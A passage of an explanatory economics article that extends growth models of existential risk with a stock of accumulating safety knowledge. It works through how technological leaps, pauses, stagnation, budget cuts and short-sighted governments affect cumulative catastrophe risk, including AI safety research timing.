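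The same assumption reverses the result of the ten-year leap. If technology jumps by 22 percent in year 75 but governments keep to the original timetable for x, the hazard is 22 percent higher at every later date, and the chance of permanent survival falls from 65 to about 59 percent. That loss is about eight times the gain of 0.7 percentage points that the leap produced with a perfect planner.

Real policy is presumably somewhere in between, since governments do respond to new technologies but often respond late. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology reduces risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments' response to existential risk is far from optimal even if we give the future no more weight than economists usually do. So a failure of this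 kind is a realistic possibility, but we can't use the model to estimate how often it happens.

Given these caveats, Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw fairly strong advice from the 2024 model. They suggest that even people who care only about existential risk should often welcome technological advances, and should support safety measures today only if the measures are well targeted and slow general technological progress only slightly.

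### How people have used the argument

Aschenbrenner presented an earlier version to general readers in an article for the magazine *Works in Progress*. *The Risks of Stagnation*, also by Aschenbrenner, introduced that article as based on the original draft. After the 2024 version came out, *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, applied the argument directly to AI. The post argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years means less exposure than taking them in twenty. It ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all".

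The paper doesn't support this conclusion. Its main result concerns speeding up all technology together, whereas accelerating AI alone would change the order of inventions. The ten-step example also includes only the danger of standing on each step. If taking a step is itself dangerous, hurrying may raise total risk.

2PM goes further, telling business executives that risk "is outrun" and that slowing down is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. But in the passage it reproduces from the revision, the safest growth rate can be finite, and above that rate slower growth is safer. The post also treats waiting as the same as stopping forever, although the proof that catastrophe is certain applies only to a permanent stop.

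Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gave a more careful account in the 2026 Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He reads the revision as showing that faster growth can raise or lower existential risk, depending on how it affects protection. In his own framework, the danger depends on a stock of dangerous capability and a stock of defensive capacity. Companies have strong reasons to build dangerous capability because it brings them profits, but weaker reasons to build defensive capacity because much of the benefit goes to rivals and future generations.

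In the lecture, Leigh warns that a society treating all acceleration as progress "risks mistaking speed for success". Leigh proposes that governments invest in "survival capital", which includes monitoring systems, scientific safeguards and international arrangements. This capital takes time to build, so a country that leaped ten years ahead in technology would not automatically gain ten years' worth of it.

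## Replacing current spending with accumulated safety knowledge

The 2024 model cannot represent anything like Leigh's survival capital, because its hazard depends only on current safety spending. Adding a stock of safety knowledge to the hazard function changes when the risk peaks, when society must spend on safety, and what happens if that spending stops, but it leaves long-run growth rates unchanged.

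### The stock model

Potential output A grows at rate g, and each year society divides it between consumption C and safety spending H. Spending builds the stock of knowledge K, which depreciates at rate d:

A = C + H
change in K = H − dK
hazard rate = constant × C^ε × K^(−η).

One percent more consumption raises the hazard by about ε percent, and 1 percent more knowledge lowers it by about η percent. This is Aschenbrenner's 2019 formula with accumulated knowledge in place of the current output of safety goods. The two are easy to confuse. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarizes Aschenbrenner's result as a decision to "accumulate safety goods", but in the 2019 formula those goods protect people only while workers keep producing them.

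None of the growth models described so far solves these three equations together, so the results below are new derivations. Some published models of AI safety spending include a similar stock, which helps check particular results.

If K were zero, the hazard would be infinite, which is as unrealistic as the result of Aschenbrenner's formula with no safety workers. Society therefore has to start with some inherited protection in the model.

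The flow model is the special case in which knowledge disappears almost at once. When d is very large, the stock is close to H/d, and the hazard becomes

constant × d^η × C^ε × H^(−η).

Only current spending matters now. This hazard function differs slightly from the 2024 one, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner write as δ̄ × C^β / A^(β−α). But a rich society in their model gives up nearly everything it could consume, so H is nearly equal to A. Setting ε = β and η = β − α then makes the two formulas agree. Their simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2, which corresponds to ε = 2 and η = 1.

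### Why the long-run growth rates stay the same

Suppose safety spending grows steadily at rate n. The stock eventually grows at the same rate, and the ratio between them settles at

K/H = 1/(n + d).

At this ratio, spending covers the yearly loss dK and leaves nK for growth. The table shows the result when spending grows by 2 percent a year. The last column gives the time needed to close half of any gap between the actual ratio and its long-run value.

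| Depreciation rate | Stock, in years of current spending | Time to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 35 years |
| 5% | 14 | 10 years |
| 20% | 4.5 | 3 years |
| 100% | 1 | 8 months |

Once the ratio of safety spending to accumulated knowledge has settled, the two grow at the same rate. The hazard then changes at the same rate as it would if it depended on spending directly.

It remains to check that the planner would choose the same path. In the stock model, moving 1 percent of consumption into safety has two benefits. Society consumes less, which lowers today's hazard, and it gains knowledge, which lowers the hazard for years. Write δ for the hazard rate, v for the value of the future, and p for the value of one more unit of knowledge. The planner keeps cost and benefit equal:

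C^(1−γ) = ε × δ × v + p × C.

The flow model has no term like p × C for lasting benefits. But consumption grows more slowly than output, so in the long run it becomes tiny compared with the stock of knowledge. The term p × C then becomes negligible next to ε × δ × v, and the flow model's condition returns with ε in place of β. If γ is above 1 and η is less than ε + γ − 1,

consumption grows at ηg / (ε + γ − 1)
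the hazard falls at η(γ − 1)g / (ε + γ − 1).

When ε = β and η = β − α, these rates equal the 2024 growth rates. In the simulated case, consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year, whatever the depreciation rate. Permanent survival is still possible only if γ is above 1.

This also holds if progress, rather than time, makes knowledge obsolete. In one version of the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety knowledge loses value only as AI capability advances. If technology advances at a steady rate, this loss simply increases d.

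Depreciation does affect the level of the hazard. Suppose that a constant budget gives the same protection in both models. With 5 percent depreciation, the stock would equal twenty years of current spending if the budget were constant, but only about fourteen years if it grows by 2 percent a year, because most of the stock dates from years when the budget was smaller. The hazard is therefore 40 percent higher than in the flow model at the same consumption and spending. The planner responds by consuming about 13 percent less, which leaves the hazard only about 7 percent higher.

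The flow model is adequate for studying only the shape of the curve over many centuries. But the stock of safety knowledge may take decades to catch up after a change in spending, and the two models give different results for those decades.

### The hazard keeps rising after the build-up starts

The hazard rises while ε times the growth rate of consumption exceeds η times the growth rate of knowledge. It peaks when the two are equal.

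The growth rate of knowledge is H/K − d, so starting to spend is not enough, and neither is spending more than last year. At the peak, spending as a share of the stock has to equal

d + (ε/η) × growth rate of consumption.

With 5 percent depreciation, 2 percent consumption growth, ε = 2 and η = 1, society has to spend 9 percent of its stock of safety knowledge each year, with 5 percent replacing what depreciates and 4 percent keeping up with the growing danger.

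Suppose a society has 100 units of safety knowledge and spends 5 units a year, just enough to maintain them, while the hazard rises by 4 percent a year. It then starts to increase its safety spending by 10 percent a year, while consumption keeps growing by 2 percent. In a flow model, the hazard would immediately start falling by 6 percent a year. In the stock model, it rises for another seven years, peaks at 16 percent above its initial level, and returns to that level about fifteen years after the build-up began. By the time of that peak, the hazard in the flow model would have fallen by 36 percent.

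An observer five years into this program would see a larger safety budget and higher risk, and might conclude that the spending was useless.

If safety knowledge accumulates slowly, safety spending and existential risk could have risen together over the past century even without Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption that the first units of safety spending are extremely productive. So even if the risk did rise, we can't use the historical pattern to determine which model is right.

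### Paying before the danger arrives

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in twenty years and there is no danger until then. In a flow model, nobody should spend anything on safety before it arrives, because the spending would protect no one. In the stock model, the value of a unit of knowledge, p, depends on the hazards that knowledge will reduce later, so p can be positive even when today's hazard is zero.

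Suppose society has no safety knowledge now but will need a stock worth half a year's potential output on the day the technology arrives. Output is constant, and knowledge depreciates by 5 percent a year. The table shows what share of output society must spend each year, depending on when it starts.

| Years before arrival | Share of output spent each year | Total spent, in years of output |
|---|---|---|
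| 1 | 51% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 6% | 0.64 |
| 20 | 4% | 0.79 |
| 40 | 3% | 1.16 |

Starting early makes the yearly sacrifice smaller, but more of the knowledge fades before anyone needs it. With γ = 2, a potential output of 10 and no discounting, the five-year program reduces welfare by 0.064 units, less than the one-year crash program (0.105) or the forty-year program (0.119).

The stock model alone justifies starting safety spending before the danger, but not decades before. Depreciation is a reason to wait. As in Vogt-Schilb and colleagues' model of clean power plants, starting long in advance is worthwhile only if rushing raises costs.

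For safety research it probably does. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model a single philanthropic funder who wants to maximize the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. The funder divides its money between safety research and influence over AI developers. Both are stocks that build up with spending and depreciate. Research, which Cook guesses loses about 3 percent a year, follows

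change in research = (yearly spending)^0.3 − 3% of the stock.

Doubling the budget raises the year's new research by only 23 percent. If no knowledge faded, a funder would need about 2,150 times the yearly budget to get ten years' research in one year. In the bare stock model, ten times the budget would be enough.

Cook and Corlouer solved their model numerically and concluded that funders should spend between 5 and 35 percent of their capital each year on reducing AI risk. Funders were spending at most 3 percent at the time. The best spending rate was generally higher when AGI was expected sooner. Funders also have a reason to save, because unspent money earns a return, which Cook and Corlouer assume starts at 20 percent a year and later falls to 8.5 percent.

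Last-minute spending still helps in their model. If the funder learns six months ahead that AGI is coming and can spend a tenth of its remaining money in that time, its expected success is 36 percent higher than without a warning. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Cook reports choosing the inputs after "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." The funder also doesn't weigh safety against anyone's consumption, as a social planner would.

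Gan finds that an AI company diverting computing power from its customers to safety research should generally divert more early than late, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. The growth models seem to imply the opposite, because in them safety effort rises as society gets richer, and Gan discusses this conflict.

But a lasting stock can't be the whole explanation, since safety ideas also last in Aschenbrenner's model and his planner still shifts effort to safety later. Gan gives three reasons for the difference. The regulator in Gan's model counts a lost unit of customer service equally at every date, so waiting until people are rich brings no gain. The danger ends when AI development reaches its final level, so knowledge gained late has little time to reduce it. And the speed of learning depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety,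 not the amount, so growth in computing power does not make later research faster.

All of this assumes that people see the danger coming. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that an advanced AI's values could become fixed before anyone realizes that growing consumption raises existential risk, in which case people might never take protective measures. In the stock model, late recognition does more harm even when nothing is permanently fixed, because society still has to build the knowledge after recognizing the problem.

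### When the money stops

If safety spending stops and consumption stays the same, the stock of safety knowledge shrinks by d a year and the hazard rises by η × d a year. With d = 5 percent and η = 2, the hazard after five years is 1.65 times its initial level. In a flow model with the same η, halving the budget would immediately quadruple the hazard, and ending it would make the hazard infinite.

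The table shows how the hazard in the stock model changes after a budget cut, as a multiple of its level before the cut. Until then, the budget was just large enough to keep the stock constant.

| Years after the cut | Budget halved | Budget ended |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 2.72 |
| 20 | 2.14 | 7.39 |
| 50 | 3.42 | 148 |

The slow response gives society time to correct a mistake, which the flow model does not, but it also makes recovery slow. If the full budget returns after five years, the hazard starts to fall, but ten years later it is still a third higher than before the interruption. In a flow model, it would return to its earlier level as soon as funding was restored.

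This reassurance applies only to work that produces protection. Restraint, such as a ban on a dangerous product, doesn't accumulate. If society ends its safety effort and consumes what it used to give up, C rises immediately and so does the hazard. With ε = 2, if society had been giving up a tenth of its potential consumption, the hazard rises by 23 percent before society loses any knowledge.

In year 400 of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, society gives up 97.5 percent of what it could consume. If it stopped doing so, consumption would immediately be forty times as high and the hazard 1,600 times as high, whether its protection came from accumulated knowledge or from this year's spending. A stock of knowledge makes a society robust to cuts in its safety budget, but it doesn't prevent this jump in hazard if the society repeals its bans.

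### Governments that look only a few years ahead

In a flow model, a government gets the whole benefit of its safety spending while it is in office, but in the stock model much of the benefit comes later.

A unit of knowledge becomes less protective at rate d, and the planner discounts future benefits at rate ρ. If the unit's protection is otherwise worth the same every year, its value today falls off at ρ + d a year. A government that counts only the first T years therefore sees this share of the total benefit:

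1 − e^(−(ρ + d)T).

With a discount rate ρ of 2 percent and a depreciation rate d of 5 percent, a government that looks four years ahead counts only 24 percent of the discounted benefit of adding to safety knowledge. The table gives this share for other depreciation rates.

| Depreciation rate | Seen within 4 years | Seen within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 18% |
| 1% | 11% | 26% |
| 5% | 24% | 50% |
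| 20% | 59% | 89% |

The longer safety knowledge lasts, the more of its value a short-sighted government ignores. Such a government would rather pay for guards than for research, even when research is the better investment. If the danger is growing, the government ignores an even larger share of the value, because more of the benefit comes in later years.

With η = 1, a government that sees a quarter of the benefit stops investing when its stock of safety knowledge, K, is about half of what a far-sighted planner would hold, and the hazard is then about twice as high. The stock doesn't fall to a quarter because one more unit of knowledge reduces the hazard by an amount proportional to 1/K², so each unit is more valuable when knowledge is scarce. This assumes that the government values survival as much as the planner does and that consumption is the same in both cases.

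Unlike Lieb's governments, which spent nothing on the lasting pollutant, this government gets some of the benefit during its own term, so it has some reason to spend.

A government may also be tempted to save money by stopping safety spending for a four-year term, putting the savings into something harmless, and leaving its successor to restore the old budget. With 5 percent depreciation of safety knowledge, about 90 percent of the extra risk comes after the government has left office, so voters who judged it by the risk during its term would hardly notice the difference.

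### Knowledge that money cannot hurry

The argument so far assumes that a richer society can always build knowledge faster by spending more. But some research depends mainly on time. Scientists may have to wait for long-term side effects to appear, or for one experiment to finish before they can design the next. If money can't speed up such work at all, getting richer no longer brings the fall in risk that the Kuznets curve predicts.

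Suppose society gains m units of knowledge a year, however much it spends. The stock then levels off at m/d. After that, consumption growth makes the world more dangerous, and the planner can prevent this only by stopping that growth.

A society whose stock has already reached this limit might have consumption of 9 and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, as in year 75 of the 2024 simulation. With ε = 2, γ = 1.5 and a 2 percent discount rate, the planner lets consumption rise to about 13 and then holds it there forever, however much technology improves. The hazard settles at about 0.21 percent a year, so extinction is certain, after about five centuries on average, even though γ is above 1. If the danger came from technology itself, as Thorstad suspects, limiting consumption would not even hold the hazard constant.

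Without depreciation the stock keeps growing, but only by the same m units each year. The planner lets consumption rise slowly as knowledge accumulates, and the hazard falls in proportion to

1/t^(η(γ−1)/(ε+γ−1)).

With γ = 1.5 and ε = 2, the exponent is η/5. Permanent survival requires an exponent above 1, so η must exceed 5. Each 1 percent increase in knowledge would then have to reduce the hazard by about 5 percent.

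These results depend on measuring knowledge in units that become less valuable as they pile up. Gan's models are more optimistic about this. They measure knowledge by the logarithm of the protection it gives, so that every year of research removes the same percentage of the remaining hazard. Write S for this log-protection and σ for the amount that research adds each year:

hazard rate = constant × C^ε × e^(−S).

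If consumption grows at rate g and knowledge never fades, the hazard grows at a rate of εg − σ a year, so it falls only if σ is greater than εg. For example, if σ is 5 percent a year and ε is 2, the hazard falls by 1 percent a year when consumption grows at 2 percent, but rises by 1 percent a year when consumption grows at 3 percent.

If log-protection also depreciates by 5 percent a year, S can never exceed σ/d, which is 1 in this example, so research can never remove more than 63 percent of the hazard. Once S is near its limit, the hazard rises at almost the full rate εg.

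The rate at which danger grows with consumption is an assumption. One formula in *The Economics of p(doom)* makes the hazard rise in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth adds about the same amount of hazard every year instead of the same percentage. Any constant σ would eventually outpace this increase. But if depreciation limited S, the hazard would still rise without end.

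Gan's figure for AI safety research in *Agreements Have a Clock* would be more than enough to offset the danger added by ordinary economic growth. Devoting a constant share of computing power to safety adds 1.03 to S each year, while 2 percent growth with ε = 2 would add only 0.04 to the logarithm of the danger.

But AI capabilities can advance much faster than the economy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything in eighteen months. Without safety knowledge, the hazard would grow about 1,200-fold over that time, so its logarithm would rise by 4.7 a year. Research at the usual rate offsets less than a quarter of that rise in the logarithm, and the hazard rate grows from 0.005 to 1.2 a month. At that rate, humanity would have about a 70 percent chance of losing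 control of AI within a month.

More money helps only to a limited extent. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, because developers also learn by studying the AI systems they have already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. Putting every chip into safety research, twenty times the usual share, multiplies the rate of learning by only 2.74. That adds about 2.8 a year to S, well short of 4.7, and leaves no chips for developing AI or serving customers.

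## What accumulated knowledge does to the results on faster growth and stagnation

In the 2024 model, a leap in technology lowers total risk and permanent stagnation makes extinction certain. Both results can reverse when protection comes from a stock of knowledge. Whether they do depends on how fast the knowledge fades, how steeply danger rises with consumption, and how society spends its new wealth.

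To keep the arithmetic manageable, suppose society always spends the same small share s of its output on safety. This is a simple rule, not what a planner would choose. Consumption and safety spending then both grow at the same rate as technology, g, and

hazard rate = constant × A^ε × K^(−η)
change in K = sA − dK.

### Why a leap in technology is no longer a leap in time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner could treat a jump in technology as a jump to a later date because the best policy in their model does not depend on history. In the stock model, a ten-year jump in technology raises potential output immediately but leaves the stock of knowledge, K, unchanged, because K changes only through spending and depreciation.

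Suppose output grows by 2 percent a year, ε is 1.5 and η is 2.5. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year and falls by 2 percent a year, so cumulative risk is 0.0500. The stock is at its steady ratio to output. Output then jumps by 22 percent, equal to ten years' growth, and continues to grow at 2 percent a year.

| | Hazard right after the jump | Years until the hazard is lower than without the jump | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving forever |
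|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 0.100% | – | 0.0500 | 95.1% |
| Jump, flow model | 0.082% | 0 | 0.0409 | 96.0% |
| Jump, d = 5% | 0.135% | 12 | 0.0460 | 95.5% |
| Jump, d = 0 | 0.135% | 43 | 0.0527 | 94.9% |

In the flow model the hazard drops at once, because the safety budget is 22 percent larger and works immediately. In the stock model the hazard first rises by 35 percent. The larger budget then builds up the stock, and the hazard eventually becomes 18 percent lower than it would have been at the same date without the jump, as in the flow model.

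With 5 percent depreciation, the jump still lowers total risk, by about half as much as in the flow model. But for the first 39 years, the society that jumped is less likely to have survived than one that did not. With no depreciation, the added safety takes so long to arrive that the extra danger before then outweighs it, and the jump raises total risk.

Durable knowledge makes the jump worse because most of the stock is old. Without depreciation, the stock in this example is worth fifty years of current spending, so a 22 percent larger budget takes decades to change it much. With 5 percent depreciation, the stock is worth only about fourteen years of spending, so it adjusts to the larger budget sooner.

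### When faster growth raises risk

In the example, the jump raises total risk if depreciation is below about 1.1 percent a year. There is a simple rule behind this number. A jump of 1 percent eventually lowers the hazard by η − ε percent, but it also opens a gap between knowledge and output that at first adds η percent. The gap closes at the rate g + d. Adding up both effects over time, a small jump lowers total risk if

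ε < 1 + d/g.

With ε = 1.5 and 2 percent growth, depreciation has to exceed 1 percent a year. The threshold is slightly higher for the 22 percent jump because the jump isn't small. With ε = 2, depreciation has to exceed 2 percent.

If knowledge never fades, the threshold is ε = 1, and a change of variable shows why. Trammell and Aschenbrenner added up risk by level of technology. Here it is easier to add it up by level of knowledge. With d = 0, adding a unit of knowledge takes 1/(sA) years, so cumulative risk is proportional to

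∫ A^(ε−1) × K^(−η) dK.

Society passes through every level of K however fast it grows, but with faster growth it is richer at each level. Being richer shortens the time spent at each level in proportion to 1/A, but raises the danger per year in proportion to A^ε. If ε is above 1, the second effect is stronger and faster growth raises risk. If ε is below 1, faster growth lowers risk, and at exactly 1 it makes no difference.

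The table shows the same jump for different values of ε, with η adjusted so that the hazard still falls by 2 percent a year. Without the jump, cumulative risk is 0.0500 in every row.

| ε | Cumulative risk after the jump, d = 0 | Cumulative risk after the jump, d = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0475 | 0.0438 |
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0448 |
| 1.5 | 0.0527 | 0.0460 |
| 2 | 0.0555 | 0.0472 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The two published simulations fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft used ε = 0.4, and the 2024 simulation corresponds to ε = 2. A fixed share of spending would not be enough for survival in either simulation, since ε is larger than η in both. The example here needs η to be larger than ε, which is an optimistic assumption about how well safety knowledge works.

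### What a planner would do with the extra output

A society that jumps could keep consumption on its old path and put all of the extra output into safety. Its hazard would then never be higher than without the jump, and would soon be lower. So the rise in risk comes from the fixed-share rule, under which most of the extra output goes into consumption.

A planner far down the falling side of the Kuznets curve would do almost exactly this. By then the value of the future is close to its upper limit, and the planner sets consumption according to how much protection exists. A jump in output adds no protection on the day it happens, so consumption hardly changes and nearly all of the new output goes into knowledge. Treating knowledge as a stock makes little difference to how much the jump reduces risk. With the 2024 simulation's values, a 22 percent jump at that stage lowers the remaining cumulative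 risk by about 3.9 percent in the flow model, 3.7 percent with d = 5%, and 3.3 percent with d = 0.

This agrees with what Trammell and Aschenbrenner report about the earlier version of their model, in which safety ideas accumulate and never fade. Numerical estimates suggested that acceleration lowers risk in that version too, or at least doesn't raise it. But the acceleration came from faster population growth, which adds safety researchers as well as consumers, so the estimates don't show what happens when technology advances faster than safety knowledge.

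This result is less reassuring in two cases. First, a society at an earlier stage, where the planner spends little or nothing on safety, would consume most of the windfall even under the best policy. In the 2024 simulation, the present is at this stage. Second, if the danger comes from technology itself rather than from consumption, as Thorstad suspects, holding consumption down doesn't stop the hazard from rising on the day of the jump. Society can only respond by building knowledge faster afterwards.

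### The safest growth rate

A permanent change in growth gives larger differences than a single jump. The table starts from the same society, with the same stock and 0.1 percent hazard, and changes its growth rate from now on.

| Growth from now on | Cumulative risk, flow model | Cumulative risk, d = 5% | Cumulative risk, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.033 |
| 1% | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.043 |
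| 2% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 4% | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.061 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.085 |

In the flow model, faster growth is always safer. If knowledge never depreciates, slower growth is safer, and society is safest if it stops growing but keeps spending on safety. With 5 percent depreciation, the safest growth rate is roughly 15 percent a year.

A shorter calculation gives a very different number. Compare economies that have the same output today but have always grown at their own steady rates. Each has a stock worth 1/(g + d) years of spending, so its starting hazard is proportional to (g + d)^η. The hazard then falls at a rate proportional to g, which makes cumulative risk proportional to

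(g + d)^η / g.

Cumulative risk is lowest when the economy grows at g = d/(η − 1), which is 3.3 percent a year with d = 5% and η = 2.5. The risk is 0.046 at that rate, compared with 0.050 for an economy that has always grown at 2 percent and 0.067 for one that has always grown at 10 percent.

The two safest growth rates, 15 and 3.3 percent, apply to different situations. An economy that has always grown at 10 percent starts with less than seven years' worth of safety spending, because most of its past budgets were tiny compared with today's. Its starting hazard is nearly seven times that of the economy growing at 2 percent. A society deciding whether to speed up now cannot change the stock it has inherited, so the 3.3 percent figure does not apply to that decision. The figure does reflect the risk of being a fast-growing society with little accumulated experience.

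The 2025 revision by Trammell and Aschenbrenner also put the safest growth rate above zero, and possibly high. The stock model gives the same result with 5 percent depreciation. It does not when d = 0 and ε is above 1, at least under a fixed share, because a stagnant society loses nothing it has learned. The hazard stays above zero in both cases, so the difference is not about whether existing technology is dangerous.

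### Stagnation when knowledge lasts

Take a stagnant society with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, η = 2, and a stock worth twenty years of its constant safety budget. If knowledge never fades, the stock doubles in twenty years and triples in forty. After t years the hazard is

0.1% / (1 + t/20)².

Cumulative risk is 0.02, so society has a 98 percent chance of surviving forever even without growth. If knowledge fades by 5 percent a year, the budget only replaces what is lost, so the hazard stays at 0.1 percent and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

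Societies with zero chance of surviving forever can still differ greatly in how long they are likely to last. With 1 percent depreciation, the stock levels off at five times its starting size and the hazard at 0.004 percent a year. Extinction is still certain eventually, but society has about a 94 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, compared with 37 percent at 5 percent depreciation.

Even without depreciation, survival is possible only if η is above 1. The 2024 simulation corresponds to η = 1, so the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t and eventual extinction is again certain. The chance of lasting a million years would still be about 81 percent.

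So a stagnant society can survive if its knowledge lasts and works well enough. But the calculation assumed that people keep the same safety budget forever, and a planner who discounts the future would not choose to do that.

Each addition to the stock of knowledge does less good than the last, because the hazard is already lower and the stock is larger. In a growing economy, the welfare cost of another unit also falls as people get richer. In a stagnant economy that cost stays the same, so at some point another unit is no longer worth its cost and the planner lets the stock level off. The hazard then stays constant above zero, which makes eventual catastrophe certain.

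Suppose consumption is 9, as in year 75 of the 2024 simulation, with γ = 1.5, ε = 2, η = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent. The hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, and the initial stock equals twenty years of safety spending at 1 percent of output. The planner builds the stock up to about 4.7 times its starting size, which cuts the hazard to about 0.0046 percent a year and gives humanity about 22,000 years on average. With a discount rate of 0.2 percent, the planner would build a stock more than four times as large as that, and the average would rise to about 470,000 years. Humanity still dies out eventually at any positive discount rate.

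The 2024 model's conclusion about stagnation therefore still holds, but for a different reason. In that model, a stagnant society could reduce the hazard to zero only by giving up all consumption. In the stock model with lasting knowledge, it could reduce the hazard far enough by giving up an amount of consumption it could easily spare, but an impatient planner chooses not to. Growth matters because it keeps reducing the welfare lost to safety spending. Anything else that sustained the safety budget, such as a constitutional rule or a permanent endowment, would have the same effect.

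### Pauses

A temporary pause is the reverse of a jump because it gives knowledge time to catch up with technology. Suppose the society in the first example holds its output and safety budget constant for ten years, then returns to 2 percent growth.

| | Jump of ten years' growth | No change | Pause of ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow model | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| d = 5% | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
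| d = 0 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

In the flow model, a pause only adds ten years of exposure to risk. With 5 percent depreciation, the stock of knowledge grows by 16 percent during the pause, which offsets more than half of the added risk. With no depreciation, the stock grows by 20 percent and the gain lasts, so the pause lowers total risk.

People who propose a pause usually also want more safety research during it. If society doubles its safety budget for the ten years of the pause, cumulative risk with 5 percent depreciation falls to 0.043. Doubling the budget for ten years without pausing lowers it further, to 0.039, so the extra money reduces risk and the pause offsets part of that reduction. With no depreciation, the pause lowers risk slightly, from 0.041 to 0.040.

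*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* states the general condition for a short pause. Let w be the hazard while society waits, R the cumulative risk still ahead, and m the share of all later hazard that a year of waiting removes through research. If society afterwards follows the same path it would have followed anyway, the pause lowers total risk when

m × R > w.

In year 75 of the 2024 simulation, w is about 0.11 percent a year and R is 0.43. A pause would be worthwhile if a year of research removed more than a quarter of 1 percent of all later hazard, which is a low threshold. If research removed 1 percent a year, a ten-year pause would raise the chance of permanent survival from 65 to about 67 percent. In the simulation, m is zero, so any pause does harm.

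The condition is easy to meet because R includes centuries of future danger and the research is assumed to protect against all of it. If the added protection instead faded by 5 percent a year, a year of research would have to cut the hazard by about 4 percent for the pause to be worthwhile. Only the net gain in knowledge counts, so a society whose research just replaces what it forgets gains nothing from a pause if it continues that research at the same rate.

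An early pause is usually worth more than a late one, because more of the danger is still ahead and the technology that already exists is less dangerous to live with during the pause. But if research becomes much more productive later, for example because scientists can study a dangerous technology only once they have it, it can be better to advance first and pause afterwards.

The condition also assumes that society resumes at its old pace after the pause. If money, equipment and ideas accumulate during the pause, technology may advance faster afterwards. Faster progress reduces state risk because society spends less time at each dangerous level, but it can increase transition risk if hurried experiments are more dangerous than slow ones.

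In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) studies the related question of when humanity should launch an AI far more capable than people. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk of the launch, but people keep dying of disease and old age in the meantime. Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favor an early launch, while intermediate rates favor the longest waits.

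The same pattern appears if the only drawback of waiting is an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Suppose a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a safe launch would eliminate the extinction hazard. If research lowers the launch risk by 0.1 percent a year, waiting is pointless. If it lowers the risk by 1 percent a year, it is worth waiting about 170 years, and at 10 percent, about 39 years.

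Bostrom recommends much shorter delays, typically less than ten years, because he counts only the interests of people now alive, for whom waiting carries a risk far above 0.1 percent a year. These delays are not meant to maximize humanity's chance of permanent survival. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### Advance notice

When safety depends on accumulated knowledge, the damage from a jump depends on how much warning society gets. In the flow model, a society that expects faster growth doesn't need to prepare, because it can buy whatever protection it wants once the growth arrives.

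In the stock model, a society warned of a jump in technology can use the time to build the knowledge it will need. In the earlier example of a 22 percent jump with 5 percent depreciation, it needs 22 percent more knowledge on the day of the jump than it would otherwise have. It is then as well protected afterwards as a society that reached the same technology gradually. With ten years' notice, it has to keep its safety budget 44 percent above the usual level until the jump. With five years' notice, the increase is 75 percent. With one year's notice, it has to spend more than four times its usual budget, assuming money can buy research that quickly.

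With full preparation, the extra knowledge lowers the hazard by about 39 percent by the eve of the jump. The jump then raises the hazard by 35 percent, which still leaves it 18 percent lower than it would have been with neither the jump nor the preparation. From then on, the jump is once again a leap in time. Much of the difference between the flow and stock results therefore comes from surprise. An acceleration that everyone foresaw and paid for in advance would look much like the one in the 2024 model.

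### When progress itself makes knowledge obsolete

So far we have assumed that the stock of safety knowledge loses a fixed share each year, however fast technology advances. But some knowledge goes out of date because technology changes, as when engineers replace the design that a safety test was made for. The faster technology advances, the faster this knowledge loses its value.

This can reverse the results even if the total rate of depreciation is the same in normal times. Suppose knowledge depreciates by 3 percent a year for reasons unrelated to progress, and each 1 percent advance in technology makes another 1 percent of that knowledge obsolete. At 2 percent growth, total depreciation is 5 percent a year, as before.

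A jump of ten years' growth now immediately destroys 18 percent of the stock, and the hazard more than doubles. Cumulative risk rises from 0.0500 to 0.0521, whereas it fell to 0.0460 when the whole loss came from the passage of time. A ten-year pause stops the loss caused by progress while it lasts, and cumulative risk falls slightly, to 0.0496, instead of rising to 0.0544 as before.

If knowledge were lost only through technological progress, a stagnant society would keep everything it knew, and the calculations for d = 0 would apply to it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes this assumption in its version with fading knowledge. Under this assumption, none of the existing stock is lost during a pause. But the earlier the pause, the more technology changes between it and the arrival of the most dangerous systems, and the more of the knowledge gained during the pause is lost by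 then. This is a reason to pause later.

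## The 2026 models of AI labs that accumulate safety knowledge

The stock-based results so far concern whole economies over decades or centuries. In October and November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published four papers that model AI companies building up safety knowledge over about eighteen months. The papers cover when a company should do safety research, who should pay for it, and whether any company could slow down despite competition from rivals.

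### Three uses for computing power

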